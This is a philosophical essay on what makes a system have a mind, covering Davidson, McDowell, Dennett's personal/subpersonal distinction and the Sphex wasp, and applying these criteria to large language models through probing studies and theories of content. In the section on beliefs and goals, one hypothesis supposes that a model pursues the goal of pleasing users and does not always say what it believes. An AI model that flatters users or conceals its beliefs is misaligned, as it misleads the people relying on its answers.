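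Suppose that a woman has lived alone on an island since infancy and has never heard a word. She sees what looks like a goat on a hillside, walks closer and finds a withered tree. She knows that goats do not turn into trees, so she gives up her belief that she saw a goat. Ludwig uses a similar case to argue that one person's views at different times can provide the contrast that Davidson looked for between two people's views. He grants that she could change her mind without having the concept of belief. But if she does have the concept, she has a use for it here, so communication is not the only thing that could give it a use.

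Davidson could say that she has only replaced one response with another. He would find this harder to maintain if she tied a strip of bark around the tree to keep it from fooling her again, because she would then be guarding against a mistake she expected to make.

Ludwig also objects that having a concept depends on what someone can do now, not on how she became able to do it. Someone who has never met another person might therefore have the concept of error, provided she could communicate if she met one. Davidson would disagree, since he held that Swampman lacks thoughts because it lacks the right history. Even if he accepted Ludwig's point, he could still require such a person to have the capacity for language.

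### Responding to reasons

According to Aguilera Dreyse, John McDowell held that a creature has a mind only if it can evaluate how far its reasons justify what it believes and does. McDowell thought that people acquire this ability through their upbringing, above all by learning a language.

The dog under the tree fails this test. If it sees the cat run across the lawn, it stops barking and gives chase, so in one sense it responds to a reason for changing its mind. But neither the dog nor a baby can ask whether the reason was a good one. The woman on the island comes closer, because she checks the hillside before deciding what is there. If she could learn to weigh evidence by herself, she would pass the test without belonging to any community. To exclude her, McDowell would have to show that nobody can learn this alone.

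Carruthers replies to both Davidson and McDowell that common sense readily allows for beliefs that meet neither condition. He can appeal to common sense here even though he rejects the common view that bees lack minds. Ordinary usage carries more weight on what we mean by "belief" than on which animals have beliefs, which takes research to settle. Parents say that a one-year-old thinks the ball is under the sofa, and they don't imply that she can assess her evidence. McDowell could answer that adult belief is a different and richer state. Even if it is, his condition would then be a mark of adult human minds and no longer the minimum for having a mind at all.

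### What would make a machine a member?

Davidson did not exclude machines in principle. Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. According to Davidson, the answers alone show at most that the computer has the syntax right. He complained that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". To find out whether the computer means anything by its words, we would have to see what in the world around us causes it to use them. To mean anything, it would also need a history of dealing with objects and with people.

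A machine might count as a member of a community because its words come from the community's speakers. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recalls two familiar examples of producing a sentence without using it meaningfully. An ant crawling on a beach happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned", and a parrot has learned to make the sounds of the sentence. Unlike the ant, the parrot has had contact with people's usage. So has a satnav that tells a driver to turn left into Mill Lane, because its maps got the name from people who use it for that street. If causal contact were enough for membership, both the parrot and the satnav would qualify.

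Contact may matter more to the meaning of words than to the minds of those that produce them. Grindrod argues that a language model's words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no mental states. Using Evans's account of names, he adds that something may take part in a name-using practice without being able to establish one. The satnav fits this description. "Mill Lane" refers to the street because local people use the name for it, and the satnav only passes the name on.

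Another possible requirement is that the machine intend to use words as others do. The man with arthritis had this intention, which is why his doctor could correct him. We have no reason to think that the satnav has it, or that a parrot does when it repeats a sentence. But an intention is a mental state, so we would need to know whether a machine has a mind before we could tell whether it met the requirement.

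Membership might instead mean being answerable for one's mistakes. When a satnav directs a driver down a road that no longer exists, the driver blames the company and an engineer changes the map. A trainer can correct a parrot directly by withholding a nut until it makes the right sounds, but this teaches it to make those sounds, not to get anything right about Nero.

Two robots that correct each other are a more serious case. Suppose they work in the same warehouse and both send the signal "crate" when their cameras detect one, but at first one robot also sends it for pallets. Whenever their signals differ, both robots scan the object again from another side, and the one with the less certain reading adjusts its settings. After a few weeks, their signals match. Each robot responds to the crate and to the other's signal, and their lines of sight cross at the crate, so they form the triangle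 that Davidson described.

Both robots may still be wrong. They could have settled on using "crate" for pallets as well as crates, and nothing in their exchanges would distinguish being right from agreeing. Davidson held that interacting with each other and a shared world is at best necessary for two creatures to have the concept of objectivity. He thought they must also be aware that they share thoughts and a world.

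Engineers could partly meet this demand. Each robot could store a copy of the other's map, mark the entries that its own cameras contradict, and use the marks to predict where the other will get stuck. It would then represent the other robot as wrong about something, and act on that. Davidson could reply that the robot doesn't have the concept of error, because that concept requires a large network of other beliefs. But he admitted that there is no strict answer to how many thoughts a creature must have in order to have any. The robots already interact with each other, so he would have to exclude them for having too few concepts.

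## Whole agents and their parts

Unlike Davidson, who looks at a creature's dealings with others, Aguilera Dreyse looks at how a system's own states fit together. In the last chapter of his thesis, he proposes that a computing system has a mind when the proper explanation of its behaviour is about the whole system rather than its parts. He adapted this idea from a distinction Daniel Dennett drew in *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

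### What a person does and what her brain does

Suppose a woman touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away because she is in pain and knows that her hand hurts. Dennett held that this is all we can say in terms of what people feel and do, and that to say more we have to talk about nerves and events in the brain. We are then no longer talking about pain, because no nerve is in pain. He called the first kind of explanation personal and the second sub-personal.

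In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson explains why Dennett wanted the distinction. In the 1960s, psychologists began to explain abilities such as seeing depth by dividing them into simpler tasks, and they described parts of the person as discriminating, evaluating or remembering. Critics objected that only people do these things, and that we don't explain an intelligent agent by putting several more inside her. Dennett replied that the explanation makes progress if each part is less clever than the whole it belongs to, until the parts are so simple that a machine could replace them. On Drayson's reading, personal and subpersonal explanations are both psychological, and the distinction alone doesn't tell us what beliefs and pains are.

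Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, thinks that personal and sub-personal explanations differ in more than that one describes a whole and the other its parts. The motions of a gas's molecules explain again what its pressure explains, but she expects nothing similar for people. When we explain why someone acted, we show that the action made sense given what they believed and wanted, and events in their nerves can't be assessed in that way.

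Aguilera Dreyse uses blindsight to argue that we sometimes have to explain what people do by their brains, even where we would expect to explain it by what they saw and decided. When experimenters ask people with blindsight to press a key in response to a light, they press it more often if a light appears in the area where they report seeing nothing. Pressing a key is not a reflex, but these people don't take that light into account in deciding, and they can't recall it or connect it with anything else around them. Burge, by contrast, holds that they do perceive the light.

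Healthy people also have information inside them that they cannot use. Dennett points out that parts of the visual system need access to signals from the inner ear and signals about rapid eye movements, though the person cannot access them. Cognitive access here means that information is available to the whole agent for thinking and deciding, not only to one of its parts.

### What the whole-agent level requires

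Aguilera Dreyse replaced "person" with "agent" so that animals and machines could qualify. He gave explanations at the whole-agent level three features:

1. They are about the whole agent, whose parts work together towards goals that concern all of it.
2. They appeal to beliefs and desires made up of concepts.
3. They apply norms of rationality, so that an action can be a good or bad way for the agent to get what it wants.

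The first feature demands more than agency in Burge's sense, which even a paramecium has. For the third, Aguilera Dreyse measures an agent against what its own memory and processing allow rather than against perfect logic, since people often reason badly by the standard of perfect logic. But a system whose states hardly ever followed from one another would have no beliefs. Similarly, an adding machine with a small fault may get some sums wrong and still be adding, but with enough faults it no longer adds.

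These features place demands on how the system is built, which he sums up as cognitive access, generality and integration. By generality he means a stronger form of Evans's generality constraint than Carruthers accepts. Integration means that specialised systems share information and serve common goals. Following the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, he adds that a general system must be able to override the specialised ones, which may do more to spread an animal's genes than to serve the animal's interests.

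He describes this last ability as reasoning about the specialised systems, and cites a 2007 review that found no conclusive evidence of it in any non-human animal. If having a mind requires such reasoning, perhaps only people have minds. The requirement also fits poorly with his objection to Bermúdez, that a system can follow a rule without representing it. A thirsty deer that stays away from a stream because it smells a wolf has settled a conflict between two tendencies, and may have done so without thinking about either. He would do better to require only that an agent can overrule its specialised systems, whether or not it can reason about them.

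### The wasp at the burrow

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket, carries it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the well-known version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

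Aguilera Dreyse takes the wasp as an example of poor integration, because her flexible navigation is followed by a rigid routine that can't draw on it. He thinks we should therefore say that one subsystem took over from another, not that the wasp flew home to store her food.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original observations. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and she had never changed her behaviour. But he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a related species, which skipped the inspection after four moves on two days and after seven on another. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 book made the story famous among cognitive scientists, left out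 the Peckhams' result, although a book in his list of references describes it.

In 1985, Jane Brockmann published a much larger test. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different positions each, with these results:

- 12 wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times.
- 10 dragged the prey in without inspecting again.
- 5 gave up looking for the prey.
- 4 did not finish for other reasons.

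Many wasps do repeat the routine for a long time, but not all do. The repetition may also be less foolish than it looks. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position stops it from getting stuck in the tunnel. Some species go inside partly to turn round. Parasites are also a regular danger, so a wasp that has just left her burrow to fetch a cricket has some reason to check the burrow again.

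Keijzer also describes a study that bears more directly on integration. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. The wasp first visits a nest without bringing food. When the Baerendses changed the number of caterpillars inside, she changed how many she brought for the rest of that day and the next. Her later hunting therefore depends on what she finds in the nest, which is the kind of connection between tasks that the wasp is supposed to lack. The same species repeated its inspection up to twenty times when Baerends kept moving the caterpillar.

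This doesn't show that the wasp has a mind, even by Aguilera Dreyse's criterion. She may have only one inherited link between inspecting and hunting, and no memory that she can use for other purposes. But he can't infer from a rigid routine that no whole agent is carrying it out. People are whole agents, and they sometimes set off for a friend's house and drive to work out of habit.

### When is the explanation proper?

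Aguilera Dreyse regards "a vending machine sells drinks" as a figure of speech, so he needs a way to distinguish figures of speech from proper explanations at the whole-agent level. If an explanation is proper only when the system really has beliefs, we must know whether the system has a mind before we can apply the criterion.

He could instead call an explanation proper when it captures patterns that a description of the parts would miss. But the warehouse robot that avoids a blocked corridor would then meet this standard. Robots with quite different programs and sensors may all go the long way round after registering a crate, and we can explain this behavior in every case by saying that the robot takes the corridor to be blocked.

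He might reply that this is only a convenient summary. He makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Saying that the seal failed leaves out most of the physics, but it is still a physical description and doesn't introduce a new level of explanation. The robots are different because the summary applies to machines whose programs may have no step in common. Aguilera Dreyse defends explanations of people in the same way, arguing that many different computations can underlie the same belief.

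Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, argues that even people have no separate personal level. He claims that the best models of human behaviour mix beliefs and conscious memories with processes that nobody is aware of, and that sorting these causes into two levels adds nothing. He also doubts that we have a good test for what belongs to the person. We can say that John's cognitive system applies a complicated grammar, but people tend to insist on their own intuitions about whether John himself applies it.

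Blindsight reveals a difference between information a person can use in her decisions and information she can't, and Rupert's argument doesn't remove it. We can describe that difference without deciding whether it marks a separate level of reality. But then we are drawing the distinction by the person's access to the information, and the phrase "properly explained" adds little.

Aguilera Dreyse himself objected to a circle of this kind in Hurley's work, because she used an animal's having reasons to explain what makes it a whole agent. His own account of the whole agent includes norms of rationality, so he avoids the same circle only if he can describe access, generality and integration without assuming a mind. He largely can, because we can find out which processes use a record, which records can combine, and whether one process can overrule another. Read this way, his criterion is about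 how a system is organised, as Carruthers's is, and it should face the same test.

### One memory and one planner

According to Aguilera Dreyse, the Mars rovers fail because their computing is divided among modules for particular tasks. Engineers could instead give the warehouse robot one memory that all its programs share and one planner that chooses everything it does.

If the camera registers a wet floor in corridor 4, the robot can use that record to slow down, to send a fragile load another way or to call a cleaner. The information is therefore available for whatever the robot is doing. Its records already combine freely enough to meet the generality constraint, and the planner can use the robot's overall aims to settle conflicts between goals.

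The planner can also keep a record of how reliable the robot's parts are. Suppose the camera's readings about obstacles have been correct on 95 of 100 occasions in good light, but on only 60 of 100 in the dark. At night the planner can ignore the camera and use touch sensors, whose readings have been correct on 90 of 100. The planner then overrules a part because of information about that part, which comes close to meeting the strictest version of Aguilera Dreyse's requirement.

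He could accept that this robot has a mind, since he thinks it wrong to exclude artefacts by definition. But he rejected Carruthers's criterion partly because the rovers don't have minds by common-sense standards, and neither does this robot. Either this objection also counts against his own view, or it fails and he loses much of his case against the other proposals.

He might ask for a wider range of abilities, since the robot has information only about its warehouse. He makes this complaint about chess computers and about scrub jays, which remember where and when they hid food and allow for how quickly it spoils. But he doesn't say how wide the range must be.

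People are not fully integrated either. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that the states with which we process grammar and early vision are cut off from our reasoning. Aguilera Dreyse can treat these as parts of a person who is otherwise integrated. But beliefs can also fail to connect. For example, a woman might hear on Monday that a bridge has closed and still plan a trip across it on Friday. The robot would not make that mistake if its planner always checked the shared memory. So if a standard of integration were low enough for people to meet, the robot would meet it too.

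### A ladder without a break

William Lycan thought that there is no sharp break between a person's abilities and the workings of her parts. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, explains this with Lycan's own example, an imaginary mechanism for recognising faces:

1. The mechanism consists of several parts, among them an analyser that codes the features of a face and a "librarian" that looks for a match in memory.
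2. The analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the image and a scanner that codes how dark each square is.
3. The scanner contains a light meter.
4. The light meter depends on light-sensitive chemicals.

At each step down from a whole agent to its parts, we say less about purposes and more about mechanism, but Lycan found no step where the mental stops and the merely mechanical begins. Aguilera Dreyse answered that we should draw the line at the level where a proper personal explanation becomes possible, which again raises the question of what "proper" means.

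Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, doubt that the steps form one smooth series. By 2017 Dennett no longer thought of neurons as simple switches and suggested treating them as small agents with their own needs. If he is right, the parts don't become steadily less clever at lower levels. The groupings that make sense of neurons may also not match the parts we get by analysing an ability such as memory. This is a problem for Lycan's ladder, but it doesn't show that there is a break between the person and her parts.

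Johnson argues more convincingly that psychological abilities have no place in the series from atoms to organisms. A cell consists of molecules, and molecules consist of atoms, but a gene is a stretch of DNA, rather than something made up of one. We call it a gene because of what it does. In the same way, recognising a face is neural activity under a psychological description, rather than a larger thing made up of it. Even if the series is gradual, it doesn't follow that describing what something consists of shades gradually into describing what someone recognises.

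This reply supports the distinction between two kinds of description but leaves open which systems the psychological kind fits, and a similar continuum arises there. Engineers could connect the robot's programs to the shared memory one at a time, and no single connection would obviously give it a mind. Aguilera Dreyse can accept this, since he allows that rationality comes in degrees, and a boundary can be real without being sharp, like the one between childhood and adulthood. But he would then have to treat the rovers as having some of what a mind requires, rather than as clear examples of computing without one.

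## Language models put to the criteria

A large language model is a harder case than a warehouse robot. It can discuss almost any subject, including its own supposed beliefs, but in its basic form it only takes in and produces text. All five proposals predate systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so philosophers have had to work out what each proposal implies about them.

### Training, probes and interventions

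A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many layers of computation then adjust each vector based on the others. For example, the vector for "bank" becomes different in a text about rivers than in one about money. Researchers call the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text its activations. The model uses its activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

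In pre-training, a program gives the model the beginning of an existing text and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is

−ln P(actual next token)

If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of Poland is", the penalty is 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. The program slightly changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, to lower the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

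Most chatbots are then fine-tuned. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores serve as rewards for training the chatbot.

Researchers find out what a model's activations carry information about by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts something, such as where a city lies, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations to see whether the output changes as expected if the model uses the information.

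A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues is central to the argument of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024). Li's team trained a model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The model learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board. Probes of the model classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board.

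A powerful enough probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from activations that recorded only the moves. So the experimenters changed the activations that corresponded to the colour of a disc. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. When the experimenters left all games with a particular one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

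Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, so tracking the board is not the same as tracking physical things. They also mention a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, which found that models can do well on existing tests of this kind even though their internal models vary in coherence.

In another early experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark found that simple probes could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained on text. In 2023 Chen and colleagues altered the activations of two older models. Pushing the activations for a city away from its correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, but pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly.

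In a 2024 experiment, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models get from a country to its capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's state is (5, 1) when it is about to produce "Poland", and that a later layer adds (0, 3). The result, (5, 4), leads to "Warsaw". If (0, 3) stands for the step from a country to its capital, adding it to the state for "China" should lead to "Beijing". When the researchers added the real vector from the Polish case in other cases, the model often produced the right capital. Sometimes the vector only moved the right capital up the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it did nothing.

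### Five requirements on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue from evidence of this kind that language models represent the world. They draw five requirements from several theories of representation, two of them from Fodor, and claim that models meet them all:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the models produce.
- They take part in processes that resemble ordinary reasoning.
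- The relations among them match relations among the things they represent.
- Something like natural selection produced them.

Evidence for reasoning comes partly from a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do the kind of addition we do on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. Later it developed a general method, which places numbers around a circle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 at 150°, and

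270° + 150° − 360° = 60°

which is the position of 2. This is good evidence that a network can do more than store answers. But if every such computation counts as inference, the vending machine's adding does too.

On the matching of relations, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2022 study of GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick. Patel and Pavlick gave the model a few names of reddish colours with the numerical codes that screens use to display them, and it could then give roughly correct codes for shades of blue, although it had learned only from text. It also learned to describe where a single 1 lay in a grid of zeros, and could still do so when the experimenters rotated the directions so that the direction words no longer had their usual meanings.

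Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a match of this kind can be mistaken for representation. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts. A model's states might therefore match the pattern of the words, which in turn matches the colours, even if the relations among the colours play no part in what the model does. Williams compares this to finding that slight differences of hue among someone's neurons happen to match something in her surroundings. Those differences don't represent anything, because nothing in her brain responds to them.

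The same problem affects a claim that Huh and colleagues made in 2024. They reported that as models grow, their internal structures become more alike, even when some learn from text and others from images, and proposed that all of them are approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that a similarity between two models does not determine what the states of either are about. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. If 1 in 100 unrelated features passes a test by luck, 100 features will give about one false match, and 10,000 about 100. When Gröger's team controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained. This weakens the argument from similarity but not the evidence from the Othello experiment, because the interventions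 in that experiment showed that the states affect the model's moves.

### Information and causes at second hand

On Dretske's strict definition, a signal carries information about a fact only if it makes that fact certain. Text can hardly inform a model of anything in this sense, because books contain errors and fiction, and a passage about Poland therefore does not make any fact about Poland certain. On the looser definition, a signal need only make a fact more probable, and the probes show that models' internal states carry information about cities, dates and much else.

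Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that it doesn't matter that this information comes through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it. Models learn from texts that were shaped by people's dealings with the world, so they too get their information through testimony.

Williams points out that we often talk about absent, past and imaginary things. The word "cow" is therefore poor evidence that a cow is nearby. This objection is stronger against some contents than others. A model has no reliable way to tell that there is a cow in the field, but thousands of texts give the same location for Warsaw, largely because Warsaw is there.

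Fodor's asymmetric dependence is harder to satisfy. Goldstein and Levinstein answer causal theories in general by arguing that cows cause texts about cows, which cause the model's states. They add that a thing need not directly cause its representation. A barometer, for instance, represents a coming storm because falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. But Fodor also requires a state's links to its other causes to depend on its link to the thing it represents, and not the reverse. Suppose English speakers began calling cows "blorps". In a model that nobody had retrained, the word "cow" in a prompt would still produce the same state, but new reports about cows would not, because they would use the new word. If, instead, the word "cow" stopped producing the state, reports about cows that used the word would stop producing the state too. So the link from cows seems to depend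 on the link from the word, and not the reverse, which suggests that the state means the word rather than cows.

A defender can reply that the model doesn't depend on any single word, since it also responds to descriptions of cows and to words for them in other languages. But all of these inputs are still text. Dretske's theory faced the same difficulty with human senses, and a person who knows uranium only from books seems to be in much the same position as the model. Fodor could say that this person relies on experts whose instruments detect uranium, but he would then have to explain why a model cannot rely on them too.

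### What training selects for

Dretske's later criterion is easier to meet. It requires that learning give a state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates. Some state in the model correlates with Poland being the topic, and training increased that state's influence on the output "Warsaw" because of that correlation. Language models therefore meet the criterion in the same way as the image classifier AlexNet. But the criterion doesn't settle whether the state indicates a country or only a pattern of words.

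Teleosemantics is meant to settle such questions by function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, because weights that reduce errors persist, much as traits that help animals survive do. Training changes weights in the direction of fewer errors, whereas mutations are random, but they think this difference is irrelevant because training and natural selection both set a standard for working normally. Their argument is plausible, and Shea's theory already counts learning from feedback as a source of functions.

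Philosophers disagree more about which function training confers. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard and most still write that it is Warsaw. A model that has not been retrained also outputs "Warsaw". This is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people will write. Pre-training rewards only the prediction, so Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text. Butlin argued in 2021 that such a task concerns only relations among words, though he has since modified his view.

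Grindrod agrees with Butlin's earlier work and adds a thought experiment. Suppose engineers trained a model on a complicated artificial language whose words stood for nothing. The model would presumably learn to continue the text just as well, but none of its states would be about the world. Predicting text well is therefore not enough to give a model's states content about the world. The thought experiment leaves open whether models trained on ordinary text have such content, because the patterns in that text depend partly on how the world is.

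Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the sceptics that a model may represent the world as a means of predicting text. For example, keeping track of the physics helps it continue a physics textbook correctly. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, the overall task of predicting text does not settle the functions of the states inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious, and find this argument most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

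Williams accepts that a pre-trained model might use facts about the world in this way, and proposes an experiment to find out. It uses cases where the most common word pairs don't match the facts. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could adjust the model's states to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the most common pairs of words. The adjustment that improved the model's predictions more would show which match the model relies on. Chen's team tested only the match with real places, and scored the models by whether their answers were true. On Williams's account, they should have scored these pre-trained models by how probable their answers were.

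Fine-tuning strengthens the case that language models have content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when people reward a model for accurate answers, states that carry information about the world persist because they help the model to be right. Williams agrees that this training can give a model the task of telling the truth. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could determine whether a model has content, since pre-training produces most of what is impressive about these models. But an ability and its function can have different sources. A temperature sensor, for example, acquires a function only when someone builds it into a thermostat.

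A more serious weakness of human feedback is that people reward the answers they think are true. In Williams's example, anyone who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". Such training selects for truth only to the extent that the people giving feedback know the truth and care about it. Otherwise it selects for answers they like. Parents' corrections have the same weakness, but a child can also look for herself.

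Wojciech Kryszak raised a different objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Engineers also tune industrial controllers until their internal states guide behaviour successfully. If training gives a language model's states content, tuning should do the same for a controller, which is little more than a good thermostat. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they deny that states with content are enough for a mind. But then their argument does not show that a language model is any closer to having a mind than a controller.

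### Perceiving and predicting

A model that receives only text does not perceive anything in Burge's sense. It may respond in the same way to many descriptions of one city, but this is not perceptual constancy, because the variation is in the descriptions and not in sensory stimulation from the city.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting words with sensory data, such as pictures, is not the same as connecting either of them with the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of such a recording from what came before. This model connects the word "dog" with the look and sound of dogs, but like a language model it learns only from data that other creatures collected.

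Burge's criterion would apply differently to the two models. The model trained on recordings might develop something like the constancies that Burge requires, because computing the size and distance of a house would help it predict how the image of the house will change as someone walks towards it. But the model would have no body whose movements the resulting states could guide, and Burge relies on such guidance to explain why a perception belongs to an individual and not just to a system inside that individual.

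### Beliefs, goals and rephrased questions

Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. They consider two views of belief. On interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it best explains its behaviour. On representationalism, which they associate with Fodor and Dretske, it needs internal states that play the right causal role.

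Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that can only write may still be able to act, since much human action consists of writing and we would not deny beliefs to someone who lived entirely through text. They also cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who had two versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The older version tended to offer more if it had already played the part of the person receiving the offer. Goldstein and Levinstein find such results suggestive but not decisive. A sceptic could say that the model was reproducing a pattern from texts about how people play.

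They regard instability as the most serious problem. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to credit the model with a lasting goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers:

- Each conversation produces a separate agent with its own aims. One wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem.
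- All the conversations serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model does not always say what it believes.

The idea of a separate agent is easier to test, because researchers can rephrase their prompts within a conversation and check whether the agent's aims stay the same. Attributing to the model a goal of pleasing somebody predicts very little, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please.

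They conclude that the evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive. They expect representationalists to make progress sooner, because researchers can examine every activation in a model, which they cannot do with a brain. But results from inside models have been disputed too. In 2023 some researchers reported that models internally distinguish true statements from false ones, and Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later criticised their methods.

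Carruthers more specifically requires that the same information serve different goals. A model can use the location of Warsaw to answer a quiz question, plan a trip or correct an essay, so it easily meets this requirement. But it gets most of its goals from the prompt, as the Mars rover gets most of its destinations by radio. Carruthers also requires that a creature's own states produce desires, and a model that only answers questions has nothing that clearly corresponds to hunger.

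The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. This raises another doubt about whether language models have beliefs, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations still change with the prompt, so it can learn from examples or corrections during a conversation. If they are right, only these temporary states are candidates for belief. The weights also guide the model's answers, but only further training can correct what they store.

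### Whose words are they?

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one person in the other's place. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus could not mean coconuts by the signal for "coconut", because it has never come across one. They concluded that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

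Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. But scientists build hypotheses from thoughts they already have about other things, and the octopus can at least draw on what it knows of the sea. A model in training has only the text, so their reply needs an account of how the model's first thoughts about the world arise.

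Grindrod thinks the debate has wrongly concentrated on theories of what makes mental states meaningful. To find out whether a model's words mean anything, we should apply theories of what words mean. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the thing named and add information about it, from its consumers, who only draw on that information. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use, because they have stored what the community associates with it. They can, for example, pick out which names in a sentence belong to people, places or organisations.

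Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's view that people keep reproducing a word because of what it does for speakers and hearers. A parrot, or a very simple program such as one that chooses each word only from the one before it, may reproduce a word without that function helping to explain why. Grindrod argues that a language model has analysed so much usage that the reasons people use a word help explain why the model produces it.

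Many philosophers think that using a word also requires an intention. Saul Kripke held that someone who uses a name must intend to refer to whatever earlier speakers used it for. Evans himself required speakers to show which naming practice they intended to join, partly because two people can share a name. Grindrod therefore has to modify Evans's theory, and he suggests that later conversation may settle which person a name refers to. This could work for a shared name like "John Smith", but it departs from the theory he set out to apply.

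Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also hold that models' words can refer because the models belong to our linguistic community. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that some of what models produce could be meaningful only if the models were genuine speakers. A name that a model makes up is a test case, because no earlier speaker has given it a reference. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), if meaning is nothing but reference, representations learned only from text are meaningless unless they refer indirectly.

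Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, doubts that any theory can show that a model's states refer, because language can only produce further descriptions of how representations might be connected to the world, and a description is not the connection itself. That is true, but a description of digestion isn't digestion either, and it can still be true of a stomach. The argument would also count against every theory of how human thoughts refer.

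Davidson would not accept any of these arguments as evidence of a mind. He required a history of dealing with objects and other people, and pre-training involves neither. Fine-tuning adds something closer to correction by a community, but the people who compare a model's answers need not be looking at anything together with the model. If Grindrod is right, a model can produce a true sentence about Aristotle without having any thoughts about him.

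### Reasons for dismissing models

Sceptics also have arguments that don't depend on any particular theory of content. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two, one based on the mistakes that models make and the other on how they work.

Sceptics point out that language models can succeed on familiar versions of a problem and fail on others, like a student who does well on her own teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Such a student has probably not learned arithmetic. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) cites further evidence that models'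 answers depend on the wording and order of the text they read and follow the statistics of their training texts rather than logic, but it does not claim to prove that models lack representations.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Other failures come from how a model receives its input. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. These replies show that a single failure proves little, but they are less effective against a pattern of failures that follows the statistics of text across many tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such a pattern could count against a model. Several of the published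 failures come from older models, so sceptics need to show that the pattern persists in newer ones.

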